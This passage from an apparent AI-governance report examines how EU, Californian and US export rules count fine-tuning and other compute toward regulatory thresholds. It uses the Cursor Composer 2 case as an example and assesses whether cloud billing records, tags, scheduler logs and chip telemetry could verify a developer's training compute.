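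The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), an export rule, also used a fraction, this time in its conditions for data-centre operators seeking approval to receive large numbers of advanced chips. Without permission, an approved operator could not train a controlled AI model outside a list of favoured countries, or rent computing to a company based outside those countries to train one. The rule allowed fine-tuning of a controlled model if it took no more than 25% of the original model's training operations.

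That test would have been difficult for a cloud provider to apply. The provider would have needed to know how much of a customer's use was fine-tuning and how much compute another company had used for the original model, and its own records would at best have helped with the first. It risked losing its approval if it broke the rules. The rule also advised computing providers in general to ask certain foreign customers whether they intended to export the finished model, which a provider can't learn from GPU-hours.

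The table applies the three tests to two original models, assuming that each test covers both.

| Rule | Limit if the original took 2 × 10^26 | Limit if it took 10^27 | Effect of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (one third) | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | The modifier becomes a provider |
| SB 1047 (fixed) | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | The result is a new covered model |
| Export rule (25%) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | The data-centre operator needs permission |

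### How much fine-tuning should count?

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer with a model just below the threshold could have improved it through heavy fine-tuning, while training a larger model from scratch would have brought the developer under the order. They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

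The 15% figure comes from an estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. This is thin support for a legal threshold, because an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance may still be too small to matter for safety. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in all three, yet they conclude that it can have a significant effect, especially on narrow tasks such as mathematics, for which Minerva was fine-tuned. If the concern is a narrow but dangerous skill, a 15% threshold could exclude the fine-tuning that matters most.

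A cut-off also produces a jump in the total. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to pretrain. If the developer adds 1.3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, or 14.4% of that, none of it counts and the total stays at 9 × 10^25. If it adds 1.4 × 10^25, or 15.6%, all of it counts and the total is 1.04 × 10^26. California's later wording avoids this jump because it counts fine-tuning without stating a minimum.

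Pistillo and Villalobos would go much further than the EU on distillation. They estimate that learning from an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they want regulators to take this into account. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as up to 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Ten is also the top of the range, so applying it to every student model would greatly overstate many totals.

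Casper and colleagues propose the opposite approach, which is to leave out whatever a developer can get for free. One argument is that an open-weight model is already available to everyone, so a second developer is responsible only for what it adds. Counting the original would also put a heavy burden on small firms. If an open model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train, a firm that added 2 × 10^24 would have a model over the US threshold, although it had done only 2% of the computation. The firm may also have no reliable figure for the original model's compute.

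These are good reasons not to give the firm a large developer's duties, but weaker reasons to leave the compute out of the total. Compute is supposed to indicate what a model can do, and a modified model benefits from its original training whether or not the download was free. An exemption could also encourage a developer to publish its base model first, then leave that compute out of the total for a more capable private version. The EU's approach seems better because it counts the original compute toward the model but normally gives the modifier duties only after a substantial modification. The Commission explains that it wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, which is similar to the case for open resources.

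### Composer 2: a modification larger than the original

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission wrote that few modifications might meet the one-third test and called the test mainly forward-looking. Eight months later, a well-documented case appeared to exceed the threshold several times over.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, released the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement didn't mention that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users found references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5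 as the base, and describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. VentureBeat also reports this as a quarter of the total compute, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining compute. Cursor exceeds the EU's one-third limit under either description. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or about nine times the limit. If it accounted for a quarter of the pretraining alone, Cursor's share was even larger, because Cursor also did reinforcement learning.

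The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says 85% of the model's total compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which is 5.7 times the compute used to train the checkpoint.

Converting these shares to FLOP requires an estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for the earlier Kimi K2. The design-based formula gives 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12, or 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, for K2. Moonshot trained K2 further to make K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads a chart from Cursor as giving these two stages equal shares, which would bring K2.5's total to about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The following figures use that total and are rough.

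| Model | Base's share | Cursor's own compute | Total | Cursor's compute as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 570% |

On these estimates, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's 10^25 threshold and both Composer models are above it. Cursor would therefore be the provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk, even though that presumption would not apply to Kimi K2.5. Both Composer models are well below the American threshold of 10^26.

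The result of the one-third test probably holds, although Cursor hasn't published whether its percentages refer to FLOP, chip-hours or money. If the shares are in chip-hours, and all of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning that performed 44% as many FLOP per hour as pretraining (the midpoint estimate from the previous section), Cursor's compute would still be 1.3 times the original model's. If the shares are in FLOP but only parameter updates count, the modification would fall below a third only if updates made up less than a ninth of Cursor's compute. That is unlikely because the continued pretraining consisted almost entirely of updates.

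The total is less certain. If the original model took only 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Composer 2's total is 1.2 × 10^25, close enough to the threshold for the Commission's 30% margin to matter. Adding the assumption about chip-hours lowers the total to about 7 × 10^24.

Cursor could also argue that these rules don't apply to Composer 2 because it isn't a general-purpose model. According to The Decoder, Sanger said the model was trained only on code and "won't help you do your taxes". The Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but its examples are tasks like transcribing speech and playing chess. Composer 2 writes plans, answers questions, runs commands and searches the web, and it started from a general-purpose model. It is probably still general-purpose, but no example in the guidelines is close enough to settle the question.

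In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the total would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the American threshold. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, while California's law has no rule on how to divide the compute between developers.

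Composer 2's compute was also spread across companies and regions. Cursor's main training job used GPUs in three regions, and a separate company, Fireworks AI, ran the model to generate rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. A complete record of Cursor's own cloud account would omit Moonshot's training and any rollouts that ran on Fireworks AI's account. The provider renting chips to Fireworks AI would see the GPU-hours for those rollouts as Fireworks AI's, although they helped train Cursor's model.

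## What do a cloud provider's records show?

Cloud providers keep records to bill their customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. These records are precise about customers, machines and hours, but most have no field for a model. *Governing Through the Cloud* draws on six providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024. It concludes that a provider knows who its customer is, what hardware the customer ordered and for how long, and often how heavily the customer used it. The provider normally can't see the customer's code, training data or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate).

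According to the same paper, a provider decides how long to keep a record based on its sensitivity and whether there is a legal or business reason to keep it. Providers therefore probably keep invoices longer than detailed measurements of a chip's activity. That could be a problem for a model family whose pretraining happened years before its latest release, because the pretraining still counts toward the total.

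### Contracts and reservations

The contract is the earliest record, and both the provider and the customer hold a copy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers check the identity of anyone buying enough compute to train a frontier model, as banks check account holders. According to the paper, customers generally specify the type of cluster and how its chips are networked when they order, and the contract often fixes the total amount of compute. An order for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggests a large training run.

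An order for cloud compute specifies capacity, and the customer decides later how to use it. Training a large model and running one for the public both take many chips, so a large order could be for either. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask customers for a high-level statement of purpose, though they concede that such statements are hard to verify.

The customer named on the contract may not be the model's developer. A company can rent chips and sublet them, or use them to run a service for someone else, as Fireworks AI did for Cursor. Egan and Heim suggest that providers investigate subletting where relevant, which would at least identify the next company in the chain.

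### Invoice lines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers a detailed usage report, and AWS's *Line item details* lists the standard fields. A line for a rented machine gives the account, machine type, amount of usage, and start and end times. Customers can also include an identifier for each machine or storage area. None of the standard fields is for a model, a training job or a checkpoint.

Google's billing data similarly lists accounts, services, projects, labels, locations, cost and usage, according to Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export*. A project is a grouping that the customer sets up, and it may or may not correspond to a model. A more detailed table breaks costs down by individual resource, such as one virtual machine, according to Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*.

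The Allen Institute made four simultaneous attempts at fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 1,024 chips in total. If it had rented those chips from AWS in eight-chip machines, its usage report would have listed 128 machines, all busy for the same 36 hours. The standard fields would not have shown that the machines formed four groups of 32, or which group produced the version that the institute kept.

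Cloud providers bill for chips by the hour, but the hours don't show utilisation or number format. Egan and Heim are therefore too optimistic when they write that hourly billing lets providers easily identify the accumulated FLOP. Some invoice lines don't even show use. For certain reservations, AWS lists the monthly fee separately, and the customer owes it whether or not the machines are busy.

### Cost tags

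A tag is a label that a customer attaches to a machine or other resource. It has a key and a value, such as "project" and "model-a". Tags are one of the few places in billing data where a model's name might appear. A developer that tagged its resources consistently could split its bill by model.

Tags are weak evidence of which model a customer trained, because the customer writes them for its own budgeting. AWS's *Using user-defined cost allocation tags* explains that customers define the tags, apply them to resources and then activate them for use in cost reports. AWS doesn't check what the tags mean. According to its *Tag your Amazon EC2 resources*, EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, treats a tag strictly as a string of characters, and customers can edit or remove tags. The usual examples of keys are "Owner", "Stack" and "Cost Center", which are more useful to a finance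 department than to a regulator. AWS also advises customers not to put sensitive information in tags, and a developer might well consider the name of an unreleased model sensitive.

Tags also work poorly for shared machines. AWS allows each key only once per resource, so a machine can't have two values for "project". Suppose a developer reserves 128 eight-GPU machines for 30 days and tags them all "model-a". The cost report then assigns 737,280 GPU-hours to Model A. If 25% of that time went to ablations and 10% to Model B, Model A's own training used about 479,000 GPU-hours. The tag could still be accurate for budgeting, since the developer reserved the machines for Model A.

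Since March 2024, AWS customers have also been able to activate or deactivate a tag for cost reporting up to 12 months back, provided the tag was already on the resource (AWS, 2024). This helps a company that forgot to activate a tag, but it means that two reports on the same month can differ.

AWS itself generates one relevant tag, "createdBy", which records who created a resource. This tag is harder to falsify than one the customer writes, but it identifies a user, not a model.

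Tags still have some value as evidence. A company that budgets by model has its own reasons to keep its tags accurate, and tags it wrote before any dispute are more credible than an explanation it gives afterwards. Tags are most useful as a check on other records, particularly the developer's job logs.

### Job-scheduler logs

On a rented cluster, the cloud provider's software assigns machines to customers, and a separate program, the job scheduler, assigns the developer's jobs to those machines. The job scheduler's log typically lists each job's name, who submitted it, which machines it used, and when it started and ended. This log is the first record in which the four Olmo 3 attempts would normally appear as separate runs.

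A job's name can be as uninformative as "run-417", so the log alone may not connect the job to a model. The command that launched the job is often more helpful, because it may include the location of the checkpoint from which the job started. Having that location for every job would make it possible to reconstruct much of a model's lineage. But if the developer runs the scheduler, the developer decides what to log and when to delete the logs, and the cloud provider may never have a copy.

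Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centres keep a registry of their chips' activities that outsiders could check. The closest thing developers already have is a scheduler log, which they design for running a cluster, not for outsiders to read.

### Storage and network logs

Saved checkpoints also appear in storage records. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, and a checkpoint from which training can resume is larger still. If files of the same size appear in a developer's storage every few hours, somebody is probably training a model. The file size indicates the number of parameters but not which branch was being trained, since all four Olmo 3 attempts would have produced files of the same size. A log of which machines read which files would be much better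 evidence, because it could show a new run loading an old checkpoint.

The bill does not include such file-level detail. AWS's usage report can identify a storage area but has no field for the files inside it. A developer can also give its files meaningless names, split a checkpoint into many pieces or keep checkpoints on disks it controls.

Network records show which machines worked together. Machines that share a training run exchange data constantly, so traffic between the 128 machines in the Olmo 3 example could reveal the four groups of 32. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that such traffic is evidence of a shared workload even when nobody can tell what the workload is. Providers also measure, and sometimes charge for, the data entering and leaving a cluster. These measurements can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the run.

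### Chip telemetry

Telemetry is the measurements that equipment produces while it runs. Chips have built-in counters that track activity such as how many instructions they execute and how much data moves to and from their memory. Machines also report their power use and temperature. Cloud providers already collect power and network data to maintain their clusters, and some also collect measurements from inside the machines.

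Telemetry doesn't record a model's name, but a provider could use it to measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Power data is less helpful for this than counters, because power use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. Even an exact count of operations would cover everything the chips did, including failed runs and ablations.

### Three kinds of service

The cloud provider holds different sets of these records depending on what it sells. If it rents out bare machines, the customer installs and runs all the software, including the scheduler. The provider still controls the network and can measure power, but it usually has no software of its own on the machines to read the chips' counters.

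On a managed cluster, the provider runs the scheduler for the customer, so it may have job names and durations. On a managed fine-tuning service, the customer chooses a base model and uploads training examples, and the provider runs the training itself and stores the result. The table shows what a provider would normally know in each case. The entries for the two managed services are inferred from what a provider has to do to run them, and individual products will differ.

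| Information | Bare machines | Managed cluster | Managed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job names and durations | No | Usually | Yes |
| Chip utilisation | Rough estimate from power | Often | Yes |
| Base model | No | Only if the job's name or settings reveal it | Yes, unless the customer uploaded its own |
| Tokens processed | No | Not normally | Yes |
| Resulting checkpoint | No | As a file, if stored with the provider | Yes |

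Managed fine-tuning is the only one of the three for which a provider could apply the design-based formula using its own records. If a customer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^9, or 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 12,000 such jobs. The best records therefore tend to cover the smallest amounts of compute, while a developer with a model near a threshold is more likely to rent machines and run its own software.

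### One cluster, many projects

A developer that reserves chips pays for them even when they are idle, so it will almost inevitably fill gaps in a large run with experiments, evaluations or work on another model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers ask customers how they used their compute and check that the answer is consistent with the usage data. A developer might declare that it trained several small models instead of one large one. The check would expose a crude lie, such as a claim that 20,000 tightly connected chips spent three months on unrelated small jobs. It would be much less effective against a false claim about which of four similar runs ended up in the released model, because the usage data is consistent with any of the four.

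### One model, many clouds

The opposite problem arises when a developer spreads work on one model over several sites. It might pretrain a model on one cloud with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then use 4 × 10^25 on another for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the US threshold, but neither provider has records of more than 7 × 10^25. If the developer also generates rollouts on its own machines, no cloud provider has a record of that compute.

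*Governing Through the Cloud* considers splitting a training run across providers mainly as a way to evade the law, and argues that it would be difficult. Each generation of frontier models needs roughly ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were set just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share below it. That argument works for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26. But a developer training a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two providers, and may use two for ordinary reasons such as price or availability.

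The paper also recommends that providers track how fast a customer uses compute, as well as the total. For example, 40,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days with 16-bit numbers. A customer who leaves after 40 days has used 5.5 × 10^25 operations, but the provider would have seen from the rate that the customer might be training a frontier model. The provider still couldn't tell whether the customer took a checkpoint elsewhere and continued training it.

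Providers could pool their records, though Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging such information. They want the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Pooling wouldn't cover sites that the developer owns, and records from those sites are also less trustworthy, because the developer measures the compute it has to report. Close partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers raise the same concern to a lesser degree.

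### What a provider may look at

Contracts usually prevent a cloud provider from inspecting a customer's code and data to fill the gaps in its other records. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers access customer data without permission only when they must do so to keep the cluster working or comply with the law, and they typically audit their own employees' access. The paper rejects direct inspection of code and data as a way of verifying training, although inspection would fill many of those gaps.

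The providers' reasons are largely commercial. Training code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Egan and Heim note that cloud companies take pride in offering privacy. Some sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Several large cloud providers also develop their own AI models, so inspection would show them a competitor's methods. Egan and Heim expect a significant industry backlash if rules intrude on privacy, and compare this to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016.

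Data-protection law restricts the sharing of only some of these records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about individuals and places far fewer limits on information about companies. A company's GPU-hour total is not normally personal data, but a scheduler log that names the engineer who launched each job is, and so is a "createdBy" tag that identifies an employee. A provider that collected those names to run its service may need a separate legal basis for giving them to a regulator, but it could often remove them without losing information needed to count compute.

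Transferring data between countries is harder. The EU's highest court has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts similar disputes if US law requires providers to report on customers abroad. It suggests that a provider could instead report to the government of an allied country where the customer is based.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. Cloud providers have to report child sexual abuse material, for example, and they answer warrants and other enforceable government requests. A regulator with the right powers could therefore obtain invoices, network records and whatever telemetry the provider has kept. However, a developer that rents bare machines usually keeps the job logs and checkpoint history itself, so the regulator would have to ask the developer for them.

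## Can usage measurements tell training stages apart?

If each training stage left its own pattern in a cloud provider's power and chip readings, these measurements could help fill the gaps in invoices, tags and job logs. Experiments in 2026 separated training from inference (running a model without changing it) with high accuracy on small systems. But the legal rules require finer distinctions, which experiments have mostly not tested yet.

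### The trace that training leaves

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which adjusts the model's parameters. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power use of Nvidia chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable stretch. Whenever the program saved a checkpoint, computation largely paused and power dropped to a low plateau. Developers usually save checkpoints at fixed intervals, so these drops recur regularly, but less often than the training steps.

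Inference has a different cycle. The model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which draws less. In the 405 inference runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, power swung between these two levels but did not fall to the idle level under continuous load. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models inference as a series of shifts between reading, writing and idle states, and its simulated power traces match the measured energy use with a median error below 5% for most configurations.

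Regular swings in a cluster's power use are another sign of a large training run. The chips have to exchange results at every step, so thousands of them speed up and pause together. According to Wang and colleagues, these swings can be large enough that operators need software, hardware or energy storage to reduce them. A battery that smooths the supply would hide the swings from a meter at the edge of the site, but a sensor on each chip would still detect them.

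Training also requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. To prevent covert training, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting each group of, for example, 128 chips to an outside connection that is fast enough to carry text but too slow for the data chips exchange during training.

### Two experiments from 2026

Earlier evidence was mixed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data such as records from an MIT computing cluster. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying chip activity from power use would be difficult if a government was trying to hide that activity. As of April 2026, Ansari had still found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

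Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published error rates in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They tested nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop part to the B200, with up to eight chips in one machine. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

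Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. None of them exposes a customer's code, data or parameters. The counter named "GPU utilization" measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything. It can show 100% while the chip runs at a small fraction of its peak speed, so it can't replace the utilisation figure used to convert GPU-hours into FLOP.

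They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label 30-second stretches of these readings. The version they would deploy first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. The second step uses only the shape and rhythm of the readings, not absolute levels of power or memory use. Leaving out the levels makes sense because they can mislead. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

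The program was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a chip model left out of its training data, accuracy was above 99%, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one type of hardware.

Small error rates can distort a total. Suppose an account contains 10 million GPU-hours, of which 2 million are training. At these rates, the program would correctly label 1.98 million hours as training and mislabel about 245,000 hours of other work as training, for a total of 2.22 million hours, which is 11% too high. The true error could be larger or smaller, because a real account has a different mix of work and a program that mislabels one kind of job will tend to do so every time.

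Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured only power, but in much finer detail. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings per second. Of these, 510 were of training, 170 were of inference and 250 were of non-AI work or an idle chip. The AI recordings covered 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

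Their classifier, also a random forest, sorted recordings of models absent from its training data into the three classes with 97% accuracy. A program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this step, so it is quieter than the passes before it and has a distinct mix of frequencies. The method doesn't need such fast sampling, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

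The 930 recordings total only 78 minutes of one chip's activity, and the conditions were favourable. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a step on a large cluster took 20 seconds, most five-second recordings would miss the update. Their inference recordings covered only reading text, not writing it, so they didn't test anything like generating rollouts. Rahman and Tajdari did include many language-model inference runs, with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

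Both teams also tested their classifiers on training they had disguised as other work. The improved classifiers caught most of it but often missed the hardest cases.

### Labels that don't match the law

Neither experiment tried to separate one training stage from another. Rahman and Tajdari put fine-tuning in the same class as training from scratch, and all of Gargiulo and Kulp's training runs were fine-tuning. Neither team lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary workloads.

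For each use of compute, the table compares the label such a classifier would probably give with the legal treatment described earlier. Brackets again mark an interpretation.

| Use of compute | Probable label | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and continued pretraining | Training | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning updates | Training | Counted | Counted |
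| Generating rollouts | Inference | Unstated (counted) | Unstated (counted) |
| Generating private synthetic data | Inference | Counted | Unstated (excluded) |
| Ablations on separate test models | Training | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) |
| Failed pretraining run, nothing reused | Training | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) |
| Training a reward model | Training | Excluded | Unstated |
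| Evaluations | Inference | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) |
| Answering customers' questions | Inference | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) |

Even a perfect classifier would therefore both undercount and overcount the compute used to train a model. Rollouts used 71% of the chips during reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so the classifier would label that share of the chip-hours as inference. If the extended run for Olmo 3.1 had the same split, the classifier would leave out about 81,000 of its 113,000 chip-hours. It would also count all four simultaneous fine-tuning attempts as training, although the Allen Institute kept only one.

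These errors can partly cancel out. For an account with many ablations and many rollouts, the estimated training hours might be close to the correct total, but only by coincidence. If the developer's mix of work changed, the estimate would no longer match, even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

The labels also don't identify the model. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted their classifier to recognise features that all training shares, so they tested it on unfamiliar models. Such features can't show which model the chip was training. Other researchers have used power or magnetic signals to work out a neural network's design, so a more intrusive measurement might at least distinguish a large model from a small test model. It would not distinguish branches of one family, which have the same design. The four fine-tuning attempts for Olmo 3 differed only in their learning rate, which changes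 the numbers that the chips multiply but not the amount or order of the arithmetic.

### Size, duration and rhythm

A job's chip count and duration might be more useful than its label. Ablations usually run on small models and few chips, while pretraining occupies a large block of chips for weeks. A rule based on chips and days would correctly sort Olmo 3's pretraining, its 36-hour fine-tuning attempts and its three-week extension of reinforcement learning. But it could not distinguish a pretraining run that the developer later abandoned from a successful one, because the two would look the same until the abandoned run stopped.

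To apply such a rule without job logs, an outsider must first work out which chips belonged to which job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowing which chips were connected for a run can help verify claims about it. Power readings might supply part of this information. Wang and colleagues calculate how closely changes in power coincide across the chips in one machine. The same calculation across a cluster could in principle group the chips into jobs, since chips in one training run have to keep pace with each other. Wang and colleagues designed the measure to study strain on electrical equipment and don't use it to group chips.

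The steadiness of the cycle might also separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. Pretraining usually processes the same number of tokens in every step, so steps take nearly the same time. In reinforcement learning, the length of a step depends on how much text the model generates, and a few long answers can leave the rest of the system idle.

The most specific sign of reinforcement learning would be the alternation between generating rollouts and updating the model. Whether it is visible depends on how the developer arranges the work. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured three arrangements:

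- **Shared chips.** The same chips generate rollouts and then run the update. If each phase lasts for minutes, a classifier that works on 30-second stretches should switch between "inference" and "training" in a regular pattern.
- **Separate groups that take turns.** One group of chips generates while the other waits, and then they swap. Neither group alternates between the two kinds of work, but someone who could compare them would find that one is busy when the other is idle.
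- **Separate groups that work at the same time.** The updates use rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, so neither group has to wait for the other at every step. From outside, the two groups could look like an inference service and an unrelated training run.

Running the parts of a reinforcement learning system at the same time wastes less of the hardware, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports that systems increasingly do this. The clearest sign of reinforcement learning may therefore become less common, even if no developer tries to hide anything.

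Saving energy by lowering clock speeds could make the phases easier to tell apart. By default, Nvidia's chips run near their top clock speed in both phases. Sharma and colleagues reduced energy use by giving each phase its own lower speed, such as 1,650 MHz for generation and 1,350 MHz for training. Clock speed is one of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari read, so the difference would show up in their measurements. It would also make a classifier less reliable if it had been trained only on chips running at full speed.

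Another sign, the repeated transfer of updated parameters, could remain visible even when the groups work at the same time. The chips that generate rollouts regularly need a new copy of the parameters, which is 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. An inference service for customers has no obvious reason to load new parameters after every few batches of answers, so repeated transfers of this size would suggest that the chips' output is being used for training. Generating synthetic data with a fixed model involves no such transfers, so in power and network records it could look just like a large batch of work for a paying customer.

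These ideas are plausible, but the evidence comes from small systems or from studies with a different purpose. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test training across several machines, though they expect it to remain distinctive because the machines communicate so much. Sharma and colleagues used up to 80 H100 chips, but they knew from their own software which phase was running and didn't try to infer it from the power readings. None of these studies tests whether an outsider could separate pretraining, ablations and reinforcement learning on a large cluster.

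### Are training and inference converging?

Ansari accepts that classifiers can tell training from inference today, but writes that this ability "may diminish" as the two "converge architecturally". The argument is based on published work about three trends: models can now gain ability by using more compute when they answer questions, fine-tuning has become more powerful, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token make it less clear which compute to count. Ansari offers no measurements showing that the power or network patterns of training and inference are becoming more alike.

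Ansari's follow-up, *Beyond Training* (2026), develops the first of these points by suggesting that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match the ability of one trained with 10^26 if it samples many answers or reasons for longer. This is a reason to doubt training compute as a measure of risk, but it isn't evidence that chips behave the same way during training and inference. A model runs no backward pass unless someone is training it, however long it reasons, which is why Rahman and Tajdari predict the opposite. A developer can rearrange the extra computation in training but can't remove it without giving up the training.

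*Beyond Training* also says the EU threshold does not address inference. This is true of inference that serves customers, but recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, which is technically inference.

Reinforcement learning is a better reason to expect the two labels to become less useful. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that post-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 17 times as much data-centre energy as post-training its instruction-tuned counterpart, largely because of rollouts, which are a form of inference. If more of a model's training takes the form of inference, a classifier could remain 98% accurate at distinguishing the two kinds of computation but miss a growing share of the compute that counts toward the legal total.

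## What total does one cloud account yield under each rule?

Applying every rule to the same account shows how far apart the totals can be. In this invented example, a developer rents 5,000 H100 chips from one cloud provider for 92 days, or about 11 million GPU-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. It then releases one language model with 100 billion active parameters. Each row is calculated from an assumed number of tokens, using 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating or reading text.

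| Use of compute | Assumed work | 10^24 FLOP | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 500 test models with 10 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens each | 3.0 | 2.11 |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 2.5 trillion tokens, nothing reused | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Main pretraining | 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 | 4.21 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Private synthetic data | 3.5 trillion tokens from an older model with 200 billion active parameters | 1.4 | 0.98 |
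| Rollouts | 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 1 trillion tokens | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Reward-model training | 170 billion tokens, 100 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning another firm's open-weight model | 2 trillion tokens, 50 billion parameters | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| **Whole account** | | **15.7** | **11.0** |

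The last column assumes 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, based on 989 trillion operations per second at 40% utilisation. To keep the example simple, utilisation is the same in every row and the figures leave out recomputed activations. A program checks nearly all the rollouts, so the reward model uses too little compute to list. The main run produced only one model, so there are no sibling branches to count. All totals from here on are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10 and the American one is 100.

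### Just over the line in the EU

Main pretraining, continued pretraining and the reinforcement learning updates certainly count, because they all change the model's parameters, and together they come to 7.6. Synthetic data, including any text the developer threw away, adds 1.4. On the natural reading of the European Commission's annex, rollouts add another 1.2. The total is 10.2, which is 2% above the threshold.

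The Commission's exclusions cover the ablations, the evaluations and the training of the reward model. They probably cover the abandoned run too, because the developer reused nothing from it. If the main run had started from the abandoned run's last checkpoint, the total would be 11.7, but the developer's duties would be the same.

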